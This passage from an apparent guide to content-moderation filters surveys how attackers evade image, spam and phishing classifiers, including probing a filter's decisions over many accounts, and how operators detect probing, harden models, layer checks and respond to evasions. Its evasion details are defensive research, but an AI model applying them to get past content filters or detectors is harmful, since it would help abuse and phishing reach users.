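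These articles appear to be unchanged at the end of 2026. The consolidated text of the European Union's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2022), the German version of the Act, lists two corrections, the later from November 2025, but no amendments. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, from November 2026, mentions enforcement under the Act but no change to it. The Act could change later. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports that the Commission opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2026 for an evaluation that includes complaint handling, and that it aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

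### Disclosures that help attackers little

Operators have a real reason for secrecy, since every detail about a filter's decision can guide the next attempt. Wrongly blocked users have an equally real reason to want an explanation, because they can't correct a mistake that they don't understand. The two interests conflict less than they seem to, because most of what an honest user needs is of little use in a search:

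| Disclosure | Value to a wrongly blocked user | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Rule the post broke | High: shows what to contest | Low: usually known already |
| Use of automation | Moderate: a reason to ask for a person | Low: easy to guess |
| How to complain | High | Low: a person will look at the picture |
| Overall error rate | Some: shows how far to trust the filter | Low: doesn't show which pictures get through |
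| Score | Low | High: shows whether a change helped |
| Component that flagged the post | Moderate: shows what to correct | High: shows what to alter |
| Vendor and model version | Low | High: allows rehearsal elsewhere |

The four disclosures of little value to an attacker are roughly those the Act requires. Husovec's list of what an explanation must contain includes neither a score nor a vendor's name. An operator could therefore probably comply by telling the user that an automated system classified the picture as sexual content, which a named rule forbids, and that the user can ask for a review.

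Complaints may even improve the filter, because successful ones give the operator a steady supply of false positives for testing and retraining. A user whose harmless beach photo was blocked has good reason to complain, while an attacker who complains about an explicit picture invites a person to look at it. Attackers with many accounts could flood the complaints system, but that would draw attention to those accounts.

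Publishing error rates requires more care. A single figure for the whole filter is safe to publish but not very informative. Users would learn much more from separate figures for each language and type of content, but attackers would also learn where the filter is weakest. An operator can publish figures for broad categories and give the more detailed ones to auditors or regulators.

The hardest decision is whether to tell users which part of a post was flagged, especially when that part is a link. Suppose criminals have hacked a small bakery's website and hidden a phishing page on it. The baker needs to know that the link is the problem, or the platform will keep removing every post about the bakery. But a phisher who gets the same message will know to change the address. The platform could give the full reason to anyone who proves that they control the website, and tell everyone else only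 that the post broke the rule against fraud. However, the phisher who hacked the site may be able to prove control too.

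## Detecting a series of probing submissions

If each of the filter's answers reveals little, an attacker has to submit many versions of the same picture. A platform that keeps a record of past submissions can detect this even when no single upload looks suspicious. Researchers call this stateful detection, after the stored record, or "state".

### From one upload to an alarm

Suppose an attacker uploads the sixtieth slightly altered version of an explicit picture. An encoder, a model trained to give similar pictures similar lists of numbers, turns the upload into a short list. The detector finds the stored lists from earlier uploads that are nearest to it, then stores the new list. If the nearest lists are too close to the new one, the detector raises an alarm, and the platform can act against the account or change the answer it gives.

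Chen and colleagues built what they believe was the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. It stores each account's queries separately and applies this rule to every new one:

alarm if (*d*_1 + *d*_2 + … + *d*_*k*) ÷ *k* < *T*

Here *d*_1 is the distance to the nearest stored query, *d*_2 the distance to the second nearest, and so on up to *d*_k, where they set *k* at 50. They chose the threshold *T* so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's ordinary training pictures if these arrived as queries in random order.

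Suppose *k* = 3 and *T* = 1. An attacker's new version might lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from its nearest predecessors. The mean is 0.3, which is below *T*, so the detector raises an alarm. A holiday photo might lie at 0.5 from another shot of the same beach, but at 2.4 and 3.1 from the next two pictures. The mean is 2.0, so the single near-copy is not enough to raise an alarm.

The encoder matters because attackers can shift, rotate or recolour each version to make the series look less uniform. When these changes were strong, the detector raised four to eight times as many alarms with the encoder as when it compared raw pixels.

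None of this stopped the attacks. An attack published in 2017 still succeeded every time, after about 14,700 queries and 288 alarms. The best attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own detector worked on 76% of pictures and set off 97 alarms. They assumed that the attacker would lose an account with each alarm. At ten cents per account, 97 accounts cost less than $10.

The 288 alarms come to one for every 51 queries. The detector can't raise an alarm until an account has 50 stored queries, and it raised one almost every time it could. An attacker can therefore make 50 queries from each new account without triggering an alarm. The cost-aware search on the commercial detector, at about 26 queries per account, would never trigger one.

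### 100,000 false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low. On a platform that receives 100 million uploads a day, it means:

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 false alarms a day

Checking the alarms at half a minute each would take more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. If 1,000 alarms a day were genuine, they would make up only about one in a hundred. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate, though their 0.1% was already well below the 5% in some earlier research on detecting adversarial examples.

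The real number could be higher or lower than 100,000. Many people upload fewer than 50 pictures, so they could never trigger this detector. But the pictures in one person's account resemble each other more than randomly chosen pictures do, and someone who photographs the same cat every day could trigger it regularly.

To cut false alarms to 100 a day, the platform would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which it can't establish on a small test set. Chen and colleagues used a collection with 50,000 training pictures. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true rate could be as high as 0.006%, or 6,000 false alarms a day.

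### Comparing across accounts

A detector that compares uploads from all accounts doesn't give the attacker another 50 free queries with each new account, but it has to be fast. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) needed 23 minutes to compare one picture pixel by pixel with a million earlier ones. The system they built instead, published at a security conference in 2022, checks a picture against 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grows as more pictures are stored.

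Blacklight rounds the colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then cuts the picture into many short overlapping strips and hashes each strip together with a secret random value. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Blacklight flags the upload if more than half of them also appear in the fingerprint of any earlier picture, from any account.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, though the slow attack from 2017 took between 19 and 48. When Blacklight also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% of the queries in the same attacks, so an attacker who continued with new accounts succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time.

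*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) returns to using an encoder, but with a store shared by all users. It further trains CLIP's image encoder to keep altered versions of a picture close together, even when the alterations are designed to mislead it. In tests with seven attacks on five image datasets, AdvQDet needed 2.66 queries on average to detect an attack, and it detected 99% within five queries. Blacklight detected only half of the same attacks within that many, though it eventually stopped nearly all.

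Wang and colleagues report how often attacks succeed, how many AdvQDet detects and how quickly. None of these measures counts false alarms, so an operator can't use them to work out how many reviewers AdvQDet would require. A system that reacts to the second or third query must be reacting to two or three similar pictures, which innocent users often upload.

Storage is manageable. Wang and colleagues estimate 191 gigabytes for 100 million queries, or half that with less precise numbers. Searching is more demanding. Comparing a picture with a million stored ones took them 2.6 milliseconds on one graphics processor. With 100 million stored pictures and an average of 1,157 uploads a second, the same method would need about 300 such processors. Approximate search methods would reduce that number considerably.

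### Attackers who adapt

The early results didn't hold up against attackers who accounted for the detector. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six known attacks and tested them against four detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. For every detector, adapting the attacks raised the success rate of at least one from almost zero to 98% or more.

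On large photographs protected by Blacklight, the adapted attacks' success rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The best attack that used only the filter's decisions succeeded on 93% of the pictures and needed about 1,000 queries when it worked. That many queries would cost a dollar or two on a commercial image service. X limits unpaid accounts to 50 posts a day, so they would take about 20 account-days there.

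Detectors still increase the number of queries an attack needs. One attack on small pictures needed about 900 queries without Blacklight and 1,500 with it. This is far less than the complete protection that the original tests suggested.

Simple repairs didn't help much. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight more sensitive, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they replaced its fingerprint with Meta's PDQ, one attack still worked on 96% of pictures. Running Blacklight together with another detector didn't stop the attacks either.

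Feng and colleagues also cast doubt on the false-alarm rate that Li and colleagues had reported, which rounded to 0.0% on small pictures. Using about a million pictures from the larger collection that those pictures came from, they found a rate of 0.2%, probably partly because each picture in a larger pool has more others to match by accident. At 100 million uploads a day, that rate would produce 200,000 false alarms daily, and the more sensitive setting would produce 900,000.

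Wang and colleagues tested their later detector, AdvQDet, against the adapted attacks. None succeeded, whereas between 37% and 100% got past Blacklight. AdvQDet also detected attackers who knew how its encoder worked within their first five queries. This is better evidence than the earlier systems had at first, but it comes from the detector's own designers, and Blacklight also passed its designers' tests against informed attackers.

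### Why sensitivity costs false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, asked whether a better design could avoid this problem. In their simplest model, the detector sorts pictures into cells and raises an alarm when a new picture falls into the same cell as an earlier one. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, and *m* the chance that an attacker's change moves a picture into a different cell, even if the picture started right in the middle of its own. Then:

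detection rate ≤ 1 − *m* × (1 − *f*)

If *m* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.1%, the detector can catch at most about 60.0% of the altered queries. Accepting ten times as many false alarms raises this limit only to 60.4%. In this model, the limit depends far more on the size of the attacker's changes than on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

Real detectors have an adjustable threshold, and loosening it raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Hooda and colleagues proved a more general version of the limit for this case, then tested Blacklight and another detector on up to a million pictures. In these tests, a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms. Larger changes by the attacker also meant more false alarms for the same detection rate.

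Larger changes also hinder the attacker, who learns less about which small change would help when the submitted versions of a picture are very different. Hooda and colleagues found that attacks made poorer progress with larger changes. Detection can therefore still be useful despite the trade-off, but an operator can learn very little from a detection rate without a false-alarm rate measured on a realistic number of uploads.

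### Judging the whole series

A detector can reduce false alarms by judging the pattern that many queries form together, as well as how similar two pictures are. Query Provenance Analysis, a system from 2024, takes this approach.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a check on the classifier's scores. Their system groups similar pictures into series and, once a series has at least 15, uses a standard statistical test to see whether each score depends on the ones before it. An attacker chooses each version in response to the classifier's last answer, so the scores tend to drift in one direction, whereas the scores of harmless lookalikes, such as frames from a security camera, go up and down at random. The operator can run this test even if users never see a score.

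Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries into a stream of 5,000 varied photographs and 2,000 camera frames. On larger pictures, averaged over five attacks, their system detected practically all the attack queries, and 6% of the queries it flagged were not attacks. Blacklight detected 91%, and 42% of its flags were wrong, mostly because of the camera frames. With settings that produced no false alarms, Blacklight detected only 54%.

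These percentages are shares of the flagged queries, so they can't be compared with the 0.1% in the earlier tests. If each stream contained 50 attack queries, 6% means that about three innocent pictures out of 7,000 were flagged. At that rate, a platform with 100 million uploads a day would still flag around 45,000 innocent pictures, although few platforms receive so many camera frames.

The extra check also slows detection. The system needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on larger pictures, compared with two or three for AdvQDet. That is still early in the cost-aware search, which takes 311 queries. An honest user could also trigger the system by repeatedly cropping a wrongly blocked photo until the filter accepts it, but few people would try 15 times.

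| System | Compares queries from | Queries before detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One account | At least 51 | Set to 0.1% of ordinary pictures |
| Blacklight | All accounts | 2 to 7, or 19 to 48 for one slow attack | Under 0.1%, later 0.2% on a million pictures |
| AdvQDet | All accounts | 2.66 on average | Not among the main measures |
| Lee and colleagues | The whole stream | About 20 on small pictures, 45 on larger ones | 6% of flagged queries on larger pictures |

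### Memes, storage and privacy

None of these researchers tested their systems on uploads to a real social network. The camera frames are the closest they came to innocent near-duplicates. Memes would probably cause more false alarms, because thousands of people post the same picture with different captions. If 1,000 users post one meme and the detector compares uploads across all accounts, it could raise 999 false alarms. Email would be harder still, since every newsletter is a series of nearly identical messages.

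An operator could avoid many of these alarms by storing and comparing only the pictures that the filter has blocked. Popular memes are mostly harmless, so few would enter the store. If the filter blocks 0.5% of 100 million daily uploads, the detector has 500,000 pictures to compare, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 500 alarms a day instead of 100,000. The actual rate would probably be higher, because blocked pictures resemble each other more than random ones do. The cost-aware search would still leave 79 blocked versions of one picture in the store. An attacker could evade the detector by triggering fewer flags, but would then need many more queries. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

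The store can't grow forever, so Li and colleagues suggest emptying it about once a day. An attacker could then stop after each refusal and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues calculate that the fastest attack they tested would take about three years this way. Newer attacks need fewer queries, and at one query a day, a search of 311 queries would take ten months. As with delayed answers, the delay hinders someone with a grudge more than an advertiser who can work on many pictures at once.

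Storing queries for longer makes this harder, but the platform then keeps more information about its users. Chen and colleagues note that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and that with an encoder the platform at least doesn't have to keep the pictures themselves. The lists of numbers the encoder produces can still be sensitive, because they may show that two people posted the same image and may remain after a photo's owner has deleted it. Blacklight's daily reset also replaces the secret value, so yesterday's fingerprints can't be matched with today's. Storing only blocked pictures would reduce the privacy risk further.

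### Attacks that leave no series

Stateful detection doesn't work against an attacker who doesn't need to probe, such as one who prepares the picture on a surrogate model. Blacklight and AdvQDet concede this, as Chen and colleagues did.

A simple alteration doesn't leave a series that is useful for detection either. An attacker has to submit 24 explicit greyscale pictures, on average, to get one past OpenAI's service, and those pictures have little else in common. Chen and colleagues also note that their method protects only against someone who wants a particular picture accepted. An attacker who would be satisfied with any mistake needs about 13 ordinary, unaltered pictures to find one that a classifier with 92% accuracy gets wrong.

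This gap is serious because the spammers and phishers whom researchers have studied mostly used crude alterations. Comparing uploads could still help against some of those spammers, even if they weren't probing the filter. In the largest campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, nearly all the pictures were variants of one image, so a store of earlier uploads might have connected the posts, as long as the stickers and noise hadn't changed the pictures too much. For this purpose the store should include accepted pictures that users have reported.

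### What to do after an alarm

With false alarms this common, closing an account after every alarm would punish many innocent users. Li and colleagues prefer to refuse each flagged query, because an innocent user then loses only one upload. On a photo site, though, that upload may be a picture the user wanted to share. An attacker can also tell from a refusal that the detector has flagged the query.

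Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the answer that the system gave to the earlier, similar query. This gives the attacker no new information, and it works well for a service that only labels pictures. An upload filter can safely repeat "blocked", but it has to judge the new picture afresh if the earlier answer was "allowed". Otherwise, it could publish a slightly more explicit version of an acceptable picture.

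A platform can respond in stages. After the first alarm, it groups the related uploads into one case without responding visibly, so a reviewer sees one series of 60 pictures instead of 60 separate alarms. If the series continues and contains several blocked versions, the platform holds for human review any further version that the classifier would accept. Intervening at this point is most valuable because the attacker wants the accepted version. The platform closes accounts only if a reviewer confirms the attempt or other evidence links the accounts.

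The timing of a penalty can also reveal which query triggered detection. Chen and colleagues propose waiting for a random number of further queries, or closing accounts only at fixed points in their history. They calculate that one such schedule would give the attacker at most 10% more queries per account. A live platform should delay only the penalty, not the removal of an explicit picture.

### Whether the detector is worth its cost

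Before building a stateful detector, an operator can take pictures known to have got past the filter, for instance because users reported them, and check whether similar versions of each were submitted in the days before. If only 6 of 200 such pictures had ten or more similar predecessors, the detector could have prevented at most about 3% of these evasions. The sample leaves out evasions that nobody reported, but it is easy to collect and reflects the platform's own attackers.

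If the share is large enough, the operator can run a detector for a few weeks without acting on its alarms. Suppose it raises 2,000 alarms a day, and reviewers who check 400 of them find 8 genuine attempts. That suggests about 40 genuine alarms a day, though with so few found, the true number could be from about 20 to 80. At half a minute per alarm, reviewers spend 25 minutes for each genuine attempt they find.

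The operator's own testers should also attack the filter with the detector on and off, and at least one of them should know how the detector works. They should record how many accounts and queries they need, and how often a reviewer stops the picture before it appears. If the detector raises the number of accounts from 12 to 60, the attacker pays only about $5 more, so most of the detector's benefit has to come from the pictures that reviewers stop.

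If the reviewer could find three explicit pictures in the same 25 minutes by checking uploads with borderline classifier scores, the platform should probably prioritize that work.

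## Strengthening the filter and catching what gets through

Monitoring for probes doesn't stop someone who alters a picture once and posts it. For that, the operator has to either make the classifier harder to fool or catch the picture another way.

### Training on altered pictures

An operator can add altered copies of abusive pictures to the training data so that the classifier learns to flag them too. The copies may simply be noisy or blurred. In adversarial training, the operator uses the classifier's weights to calculate changes that fool it, then trains it on the altered pictures.

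Both methods appear in a large comparison by Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*. They trained 240 models on three easy tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. Some models had ordinary training. The rest learned from collections in which altered pictures made up a fifth of the total, with nine different methods of choosing them. The researchers then prepared attacks on separate models, which could differ from the target in design, source of pictures or balance between the classes, much as a surrogate differs from a hidden filter. They measured the benefit like this:

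mitigation rate = (success rate before − success rate after) ÷ success rate before

If training cuts an attack's success from 40% to 10%, the mitigation rate is 75%. If success rises from 5% to 7%, the rate is −40%.

The best method, which kept generating new and stronger attacks during training, often cut the success of strong attacks by more than 60%. Training on simple alterations brought smaller but steadier gains. However, in 20.53% of the assessments the training made the attack more successful, by about a third on average. Calculated from the researchers' breakdown, the share of such cases was roughly 8% when the attacker's model matched the target in every respect and 24% when it matched in none.

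Nearly three quarters of these failures involved attacks that had worked less than 20% of the time, and Marchiori and colleagues consider them fairly unimportant. Such failures matter more for an upload filter. If a blind alteration's bypass rate rises from 4% to 6%, the attacker triggers about 16 flags per accepted picture instead of 24.

Performance on unaltered pictures hardly changed with eight of the nine methods, and fell by about 4% with the other. But these tests used equal numbers of each class, and can't rule out a small rise in false positives. On a platform with 10 million uploads a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean 10,000 more false flags. The hardened model needs no more computation to run, because it is the same size, but training it takes nearly twice as long if a fifth of the pictures need four extra rounds of calculation each time they are used.

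Deepfake detectors, which look for faces that software has swapped or changed, resemble an abuse filter more than a model that recognises cats does. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested adversarial training on five of them. The most varied form of this training cut the success rate of attacks prepared on a different model from 68.7% to 6.2% when the pictures came from the collection the detectors had trained on. With pictures from a second collection, the success rate went from 55.8% to 57.0%. Those last two figures include pictures that the detectors would have misjudged even without an attack, but they show no sign of an overall benefit. The pictures on a live platform resemble the second collection, because users keep posting kinds that the training data lacks.

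The detectors also mainly learned to resist the attacks they had trained on. After training on all three of the researchers' attacks, they missed 1.1% of attempts prepared on a model of the same design. When the researchers left one attack out of the training, that attack succeeded 30% to 36% of the time.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, hardened only CLIP's image encoder. They retrained it to make this quantity as small as possible:

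the largest value of ‖φ_old(*x*) − φ_new(*x* + δ)‖² over all permitted changes δ

Here φ(*x*) is the encoder's list of numbers for picture *x*. The new encoder therefore gives an altered picture nearly the same list that the old one gave the original. When used to recognise explicit pictures by their similarity to known examples, the new encoder was 75% accurate under attack, compared with less than 40% for the alternatives. On unaltered pictures it performed about as well as ordinary CLIP.

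The new encoder addresses attacks like the one by Zhang and colleagues, who used public versions of CLIP to prepare explicit pictures. An operator whose classifier uses CLIP can swap it in, and it should take no longer to run. But the test attack changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The pictures that got past the commercial detector in 2023 needed changes of up to 32 steps, and the noise that spammers add is probably even more visible.

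Further training on relevant pictures can also help, even if the pictures are unaltered. Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA further on UnsafeBench and report that it became much more robust to attacks of the same strength. They used LoRA, which trains a small added component and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so it takes far less computation than retraining the whole model.

### Cleaning up the input

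Normalisation means converting every input to a standard form before the classifier processes it. For text, the filter can remove invisible characters and replace lookalike letters. For pictures, it can smooth noise or undo a strange colour change. Normalisation needs little computation and works mainly against blind alterations.

Cleaning text rarely destroys anything a reader needs, but cleaning pictures can. An operator might convert every upload to greyscale before sending it to OpenAI's service, hoping to make colour tricks useless. But tests by Alecci and colleagues showed that greyscale alone gets some pornographic pictures past that service, so the operator would cause misses even when the uploader had altered nothing. Smoothing carries a similar risk because it removes noise but adds blur, which can also get pictures past the service.

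It is safer to check both the original and the cleaned copy, and act if the classifier flags either. An altered picture then has to get past the classifier in every version. But each extra version requires another classification and can add false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pictures, checking three versions will wrongly flag 0.5% to 1.5%, depending on how often the errors coincide. With 10 million uploads a day, that is 50,000 to 150,000 pictures.

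An operator can reduce both drawbacks by checking extra versions only for new accounts. If those accounts submit 5% of uploads, classifying three versions of each instead of one adds 10% to the total number of classifications. The operator can also send an upload for review, rather than block it automatically, when its versions get different results.

Neither measure stops an attacker from using the filter's decisions to search for a way past it, because the attacker is testing the whole filter, including the cleaning step. Cleaning may make the search harder, as rounding colour values to whole numbers seems to have done in the 2023 test on a commercial detector.

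### Text models that tolerate misspelling

Someone has to list the tricks before rules can clean up the text. RETVec, a Google component for text classifiers, instead learns to tolerate misspellings in general. It converts the characters of each word into binary code, which a small network turns into 256 numbers. Google trained this network on words from more than 157 languages, together with misspelled copies, so that a word and its misspellings get similar numbers. The classifier then has a good chance of recognising a word even if that misspelling was not in its training data.

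Google (2023) reported that RETVec improved the detection rate of Gmail's spam classifier by 38%, lowered its false-positive rate by 19.4% and cut its use of TPUs (Google's AI chips) by 83%, an unusual combination for a defence.

The 38% is the share of spam missed by the old version that the new one would catch, as *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains. The share of all spam caught rose by only about 0.51 percentage points, at a false-positive rate of 0.80%. The old version must therefore have missed about 1.3% of spam (0.51 ÷ 0.38), and the new one about 0.8%. Out of a million spam messages, roughly 5,100 fewer get through, which is still a lot at Gmail's volume.

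Misspellings can still fool a classifier that uses RETVec. In a laboratory test on a news-topic classifier, automated misspelling attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time with RETVec and 71.3% with SentencePiece, the component RETVec replaced in Gmail's test. RETVec also isn't designed to help when a spammer adds correctly spelled, harmless words or when a language model rewrites the whole message.

### How much a second layer adds

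None of these measures catches everything, so a filter needs several layers. When someone uploads a picture, the service can first compare its hash with those of known abusive images, which takes little compute. A classifier then scores the picture. If the score is inconclusive, a larger multimodal model, which can interpret pictures and text together, checks the picture again. The uploader's history and any links in the post affect how strict the filter should be. A person decides the cases that remain unclear, and users can report abuse that the filter has accepted.

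The share of abuse that gets past two layers is:

missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If each layer misses 30% and their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% gets through. If the second layer catches only a third of what the first misses, 0.3 × 2/3 = 20% gets through. Both cases are possible with layers that look equally good when tested separately:

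| Out of 100 abusive items | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers catch | 49 | 60 |
| Only the first catches | 21 | 10 |
| Only the second catches | 21 | 10 |
| Both layers miss | 9 | 20 |

Different detectors can miss many of the same pictures. In Yuan and colleagues' results, four detectors each missed between 60% and 72% of the spammers' altered pictures. If the errors had been independent, about 19% of the pictures would have evaded all four, but 35.6% did. The comparison is rough because of how the researchers selected the pictures.

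An operator that sends only doubtful pictures to the larger model saves money, but misses any altered picture that the first classifier confidently accepts. The pictures that Zhang and colleagues altered, for example, got confident safe verdicts. The operator should therefore also send the larger model some pictures with safe scores, especially from new accounts.

A large platform may be able to check every picture with a large model. *SafeVision* (2025) reports that one such model takes 0.065 seconds per picture, or 0.313 seconds in a comparison that also covered explanations. Checking 10 million pictures a day would need about eight processors at the faster speed and 36 at the slower one, assuming hardware like the researchers'. Human review is likely to cost much more. If the model sends 0.2% of the pictures to reviewers and each takes half a minute, they need about 167 hours a day.

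### Why similar models fail together

Explicit-image classifiers from different companies can share the same public component. Many rely on CLIP, so an alteration that misleads CLIP can get past all of them. Adding a second CLIP-based classifier gives little extra protection, even if it has its own threshold.

Detectors with different designs may also fail together if they were trained on the same data. Serrano and colleagues trained five deepfake detectors on one dataset, some of which analyze pixels and others patterns of fine detail. The strongest attack, prepared against one detector, fooled the others 89.8% of the time.

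The best way to choose a second layer is to test candidates on pictures that got past the first. Suppose an operator has 200 of these pictures. One product has 95% accuracy overall but catches only 40 of them, while another has 85% accuracy and catches 120. The less accurate product adds more, as long as the operator uses it only to send pictures for review and can handle its extra false alarms.

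Operators that can run their own models could also use ShieldGemma 2, Google's image moderation model (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025). Its developers used an image generator to produce varied and difficult training pictures. They report that it classifies images better than comparable models on benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure how well it would complement a particular filter. Because the model is public, attackers can also practise on it in private.

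### Signals that are costly to fake

A second model that checks the same content may repeat the first model's mistake. Rewriting a message or blurring a picture doesn't change signals from outside the content, such as how long a sender has sent normal mail, how old a linked domain is, or whether an advertiser has paid reliably for months.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, estimated how much such signals help. They scored the effort of every change a phisher could make to a site's features. Changes possible within a day, such as editing the page's code, scored one or two. Changes that take weeks, such as building up traffic or acquiring an older domain, scored four or eight. They then calculated the least effort needed to get past each of four kinds of classifier.

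The classifiers were between 92.7% and 96.5% accurate on ordinary test pages, but an attacker could get the typical detected phishing page past any of them with two units of effort. Most of the easiest evasions changed the same three features. A more complex classifier gave little extra protection because one or two easy changes could still reverse its decision.

Switching mostly to signals that are hard to fake didn't solve the problem by itself. Allagan and colleagues tested eight features, only one of which was easy to fake, the site's security certificate. Nearly every successful evasion started with that feature, and the typical evasion still took two units of effort. When they also assumed that a phisher couldn't make the harder features look fully legitimate in time, 17% to 19% of the pages couldn't evade detection for three of the four classifiers. But using fewer features had reduced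 the best classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 90.4%. The researchers assumed the effort values themselves, and the data, published in 2015, lacks many signals that current filters use.

An operator doesn't have to discard the cheap signals to benefit from the expensive ones. Suppose 1% of incoming messages are phishing, so the odds are 1 to 99. If half of phishing messages but only 0.5% of legitimate ones link to a domain less than a week old, such a link multiplies the odds by 100 and makes them about even. If the wording is ten times as common in phishing as in legitimate mail, the odds rise to about 10 to 1, or 91%. (This assumes that the two signs are independent, and the figures are invented.)

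A phisher who rewrites the message in neutral language removes the factor of ten, but the odds that it is phishing are still even, which is high enough to hold the message for a closer look. If the phisher adds text that is ten times as common in legitimate mail, the odds fall to 1 to 10. The operator can prevent this with a rule that innocent wording never offsets the suspicion raised by a new domain.

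Treating new domains and accounts as suspicious causes more false alarms for newcomers. In the example, 5,000 out of every million legitimate messages link to a new domain, and some will come from shops that opened that week. Newness alone should therefore lead to a delay, a limit or another check, but not a block. Attackers can also steal an established account and its history, as in the campaign that Microsoft described, so a sudden change in an old account's behavior is also worth checking.

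### Rescanning stored material

A better model checks only future uploads unless the operator also runs it on pictures already stored. At 0.065 seconds per picture, checking a billion stored pictures would take one processor about 750 days, or 50 processors about 15 days. False positives are a bigger problem than processing time, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce a million wrong flags, many on family photographs that have been online for years.

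The operator can start with pictures that were uploaded in the last few weeks, have many viewers, or come from accounts that have since broken the rules. It should use a stricter threshold than for new uploads and have a person confirm removals of old material.

Rescanning takes much less computation if the service keeps the right records. If it stores each picture's hash, it only has to compare the old hashes with new entries on the list. If it stores the encoder's output for each picture and changes only the small classifier that uses this output, it can reclassify the whole collection without processing any pictures again. These records are sensitive, so the operator has to delete them when a user deletes the picture.

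### After discovering an evasion

Suppose a user reports an explicit picture with a faint pattern over it, which the filter had scored as safe. Staff first contain the problem by removing the picture and adding its hash to the service's own blocklist, which stops at least close copies. For a few days, they can also hold other uploads with that pattern for review. If 0.05% of 10 million daily uploads have the pattern, reviewers get 5,000 pictures a day, or about 42 hours of work. This temporary rule needs an end date, because otherwise it will keep delaying innocent pictures after the attacker has switched to something else.

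Next, staff search for similar items among recent uploads, in posts from the same or linked accounts, and wherever the same web address appears. This lets them remove more of the abuse and see how long the trick has worked. The blocklist may be enough if they find three pictures, but if they find 3,000, the operator needs to change the model.

Retraining may need only a few examples. *AEIOU* (2024) describes a filter for requests to image generators. After its developers added 25 successful evasions to the training data, each with a weight of 50, one attack's success rate fell to 7%. With such heavy weights, a picture classifier could easily learn to treat the evasion pattern itself as abusive. To prevent this, the operator can add harmless pictures with the same pattern, labelled as harmless.

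The operator must then check for new errors. In about one in five of Marchiori and colleagues' assessments, a model became more vulnerable to some attack, so staff should rerun the full set of tests, including old alterations and pictures that users have successfully appealed. They can also run both models side by side for a few days, without acting on the new model's decisions, and manually review a sample of the pictures on which their decisions differ. If the new model causes problems after release, the operator should be able to return to the old one within minutes.

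Finally, the operator should tell those affected about the evasion. The vendor of a bought classifier can fix the weakness for all its customers, and other platforms may be hosting the same pictures. An email provider can move delivered phishing messages out of inboxes and warn anyone who clicked. The operator should share hashes and web addresses widely but give working examples only to people who need them to fix the weakness. Suspected child-abuse material must go through the legal reporting channels instead.

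### What to do first

A small service that buys its classifier can't retrain it, while a large platform can change almost everything but needs to know which change will help. A reasonable order for each would be:

| Priority | Small service with a bought classifier | Large platform with its own models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match uploads against lists of known abuse | Keep records that let staff trace an evasion and search for similar items |
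| 2 | Make reporting easy and have a person respond quickly | Use account, link and payment signals, and limit new accounts |
| 3 | Limit new accounts and review their first uploads | Clean up inputs and retrain on alterations found on the platform |
| 4 | Test the classifier's settings on altered pictures | Add a second model chosen for what the first one misses |
| 5 | Check doubtful uploads with a second, different service | Rescan recent and popular material after each update |
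| 6 | Keep enough records to search after an evasion | Try adversarial training or a hardened encoder |

The small service's strongest advantage is that it receives few enough uploads for a person to check every picture from a new account. If it receives 2,000 uploads a day and 5% come from new accounts, one person can look at all 100 of those pictures in 50 minutes. This check works against noise, colour changes and pictures prepared on a surrogate model, because none of them hides the content from a person. A free second classifier could check the same 100 pictures, but it might miss the same ones as the first.

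For the large platform, the records of real evasions come first because every later step depends on them. Without them, its staff can't tell which alterations to train on or which second model to choose. Adversarial training comes last because it mainly addresses calculated attacks, which researchers have rarely found spammers and phishers using, and because its benefit may disappear on new kinds of pictures. A platform that finds many calculated alterations among the evasions it records should start adversarial training earlier.
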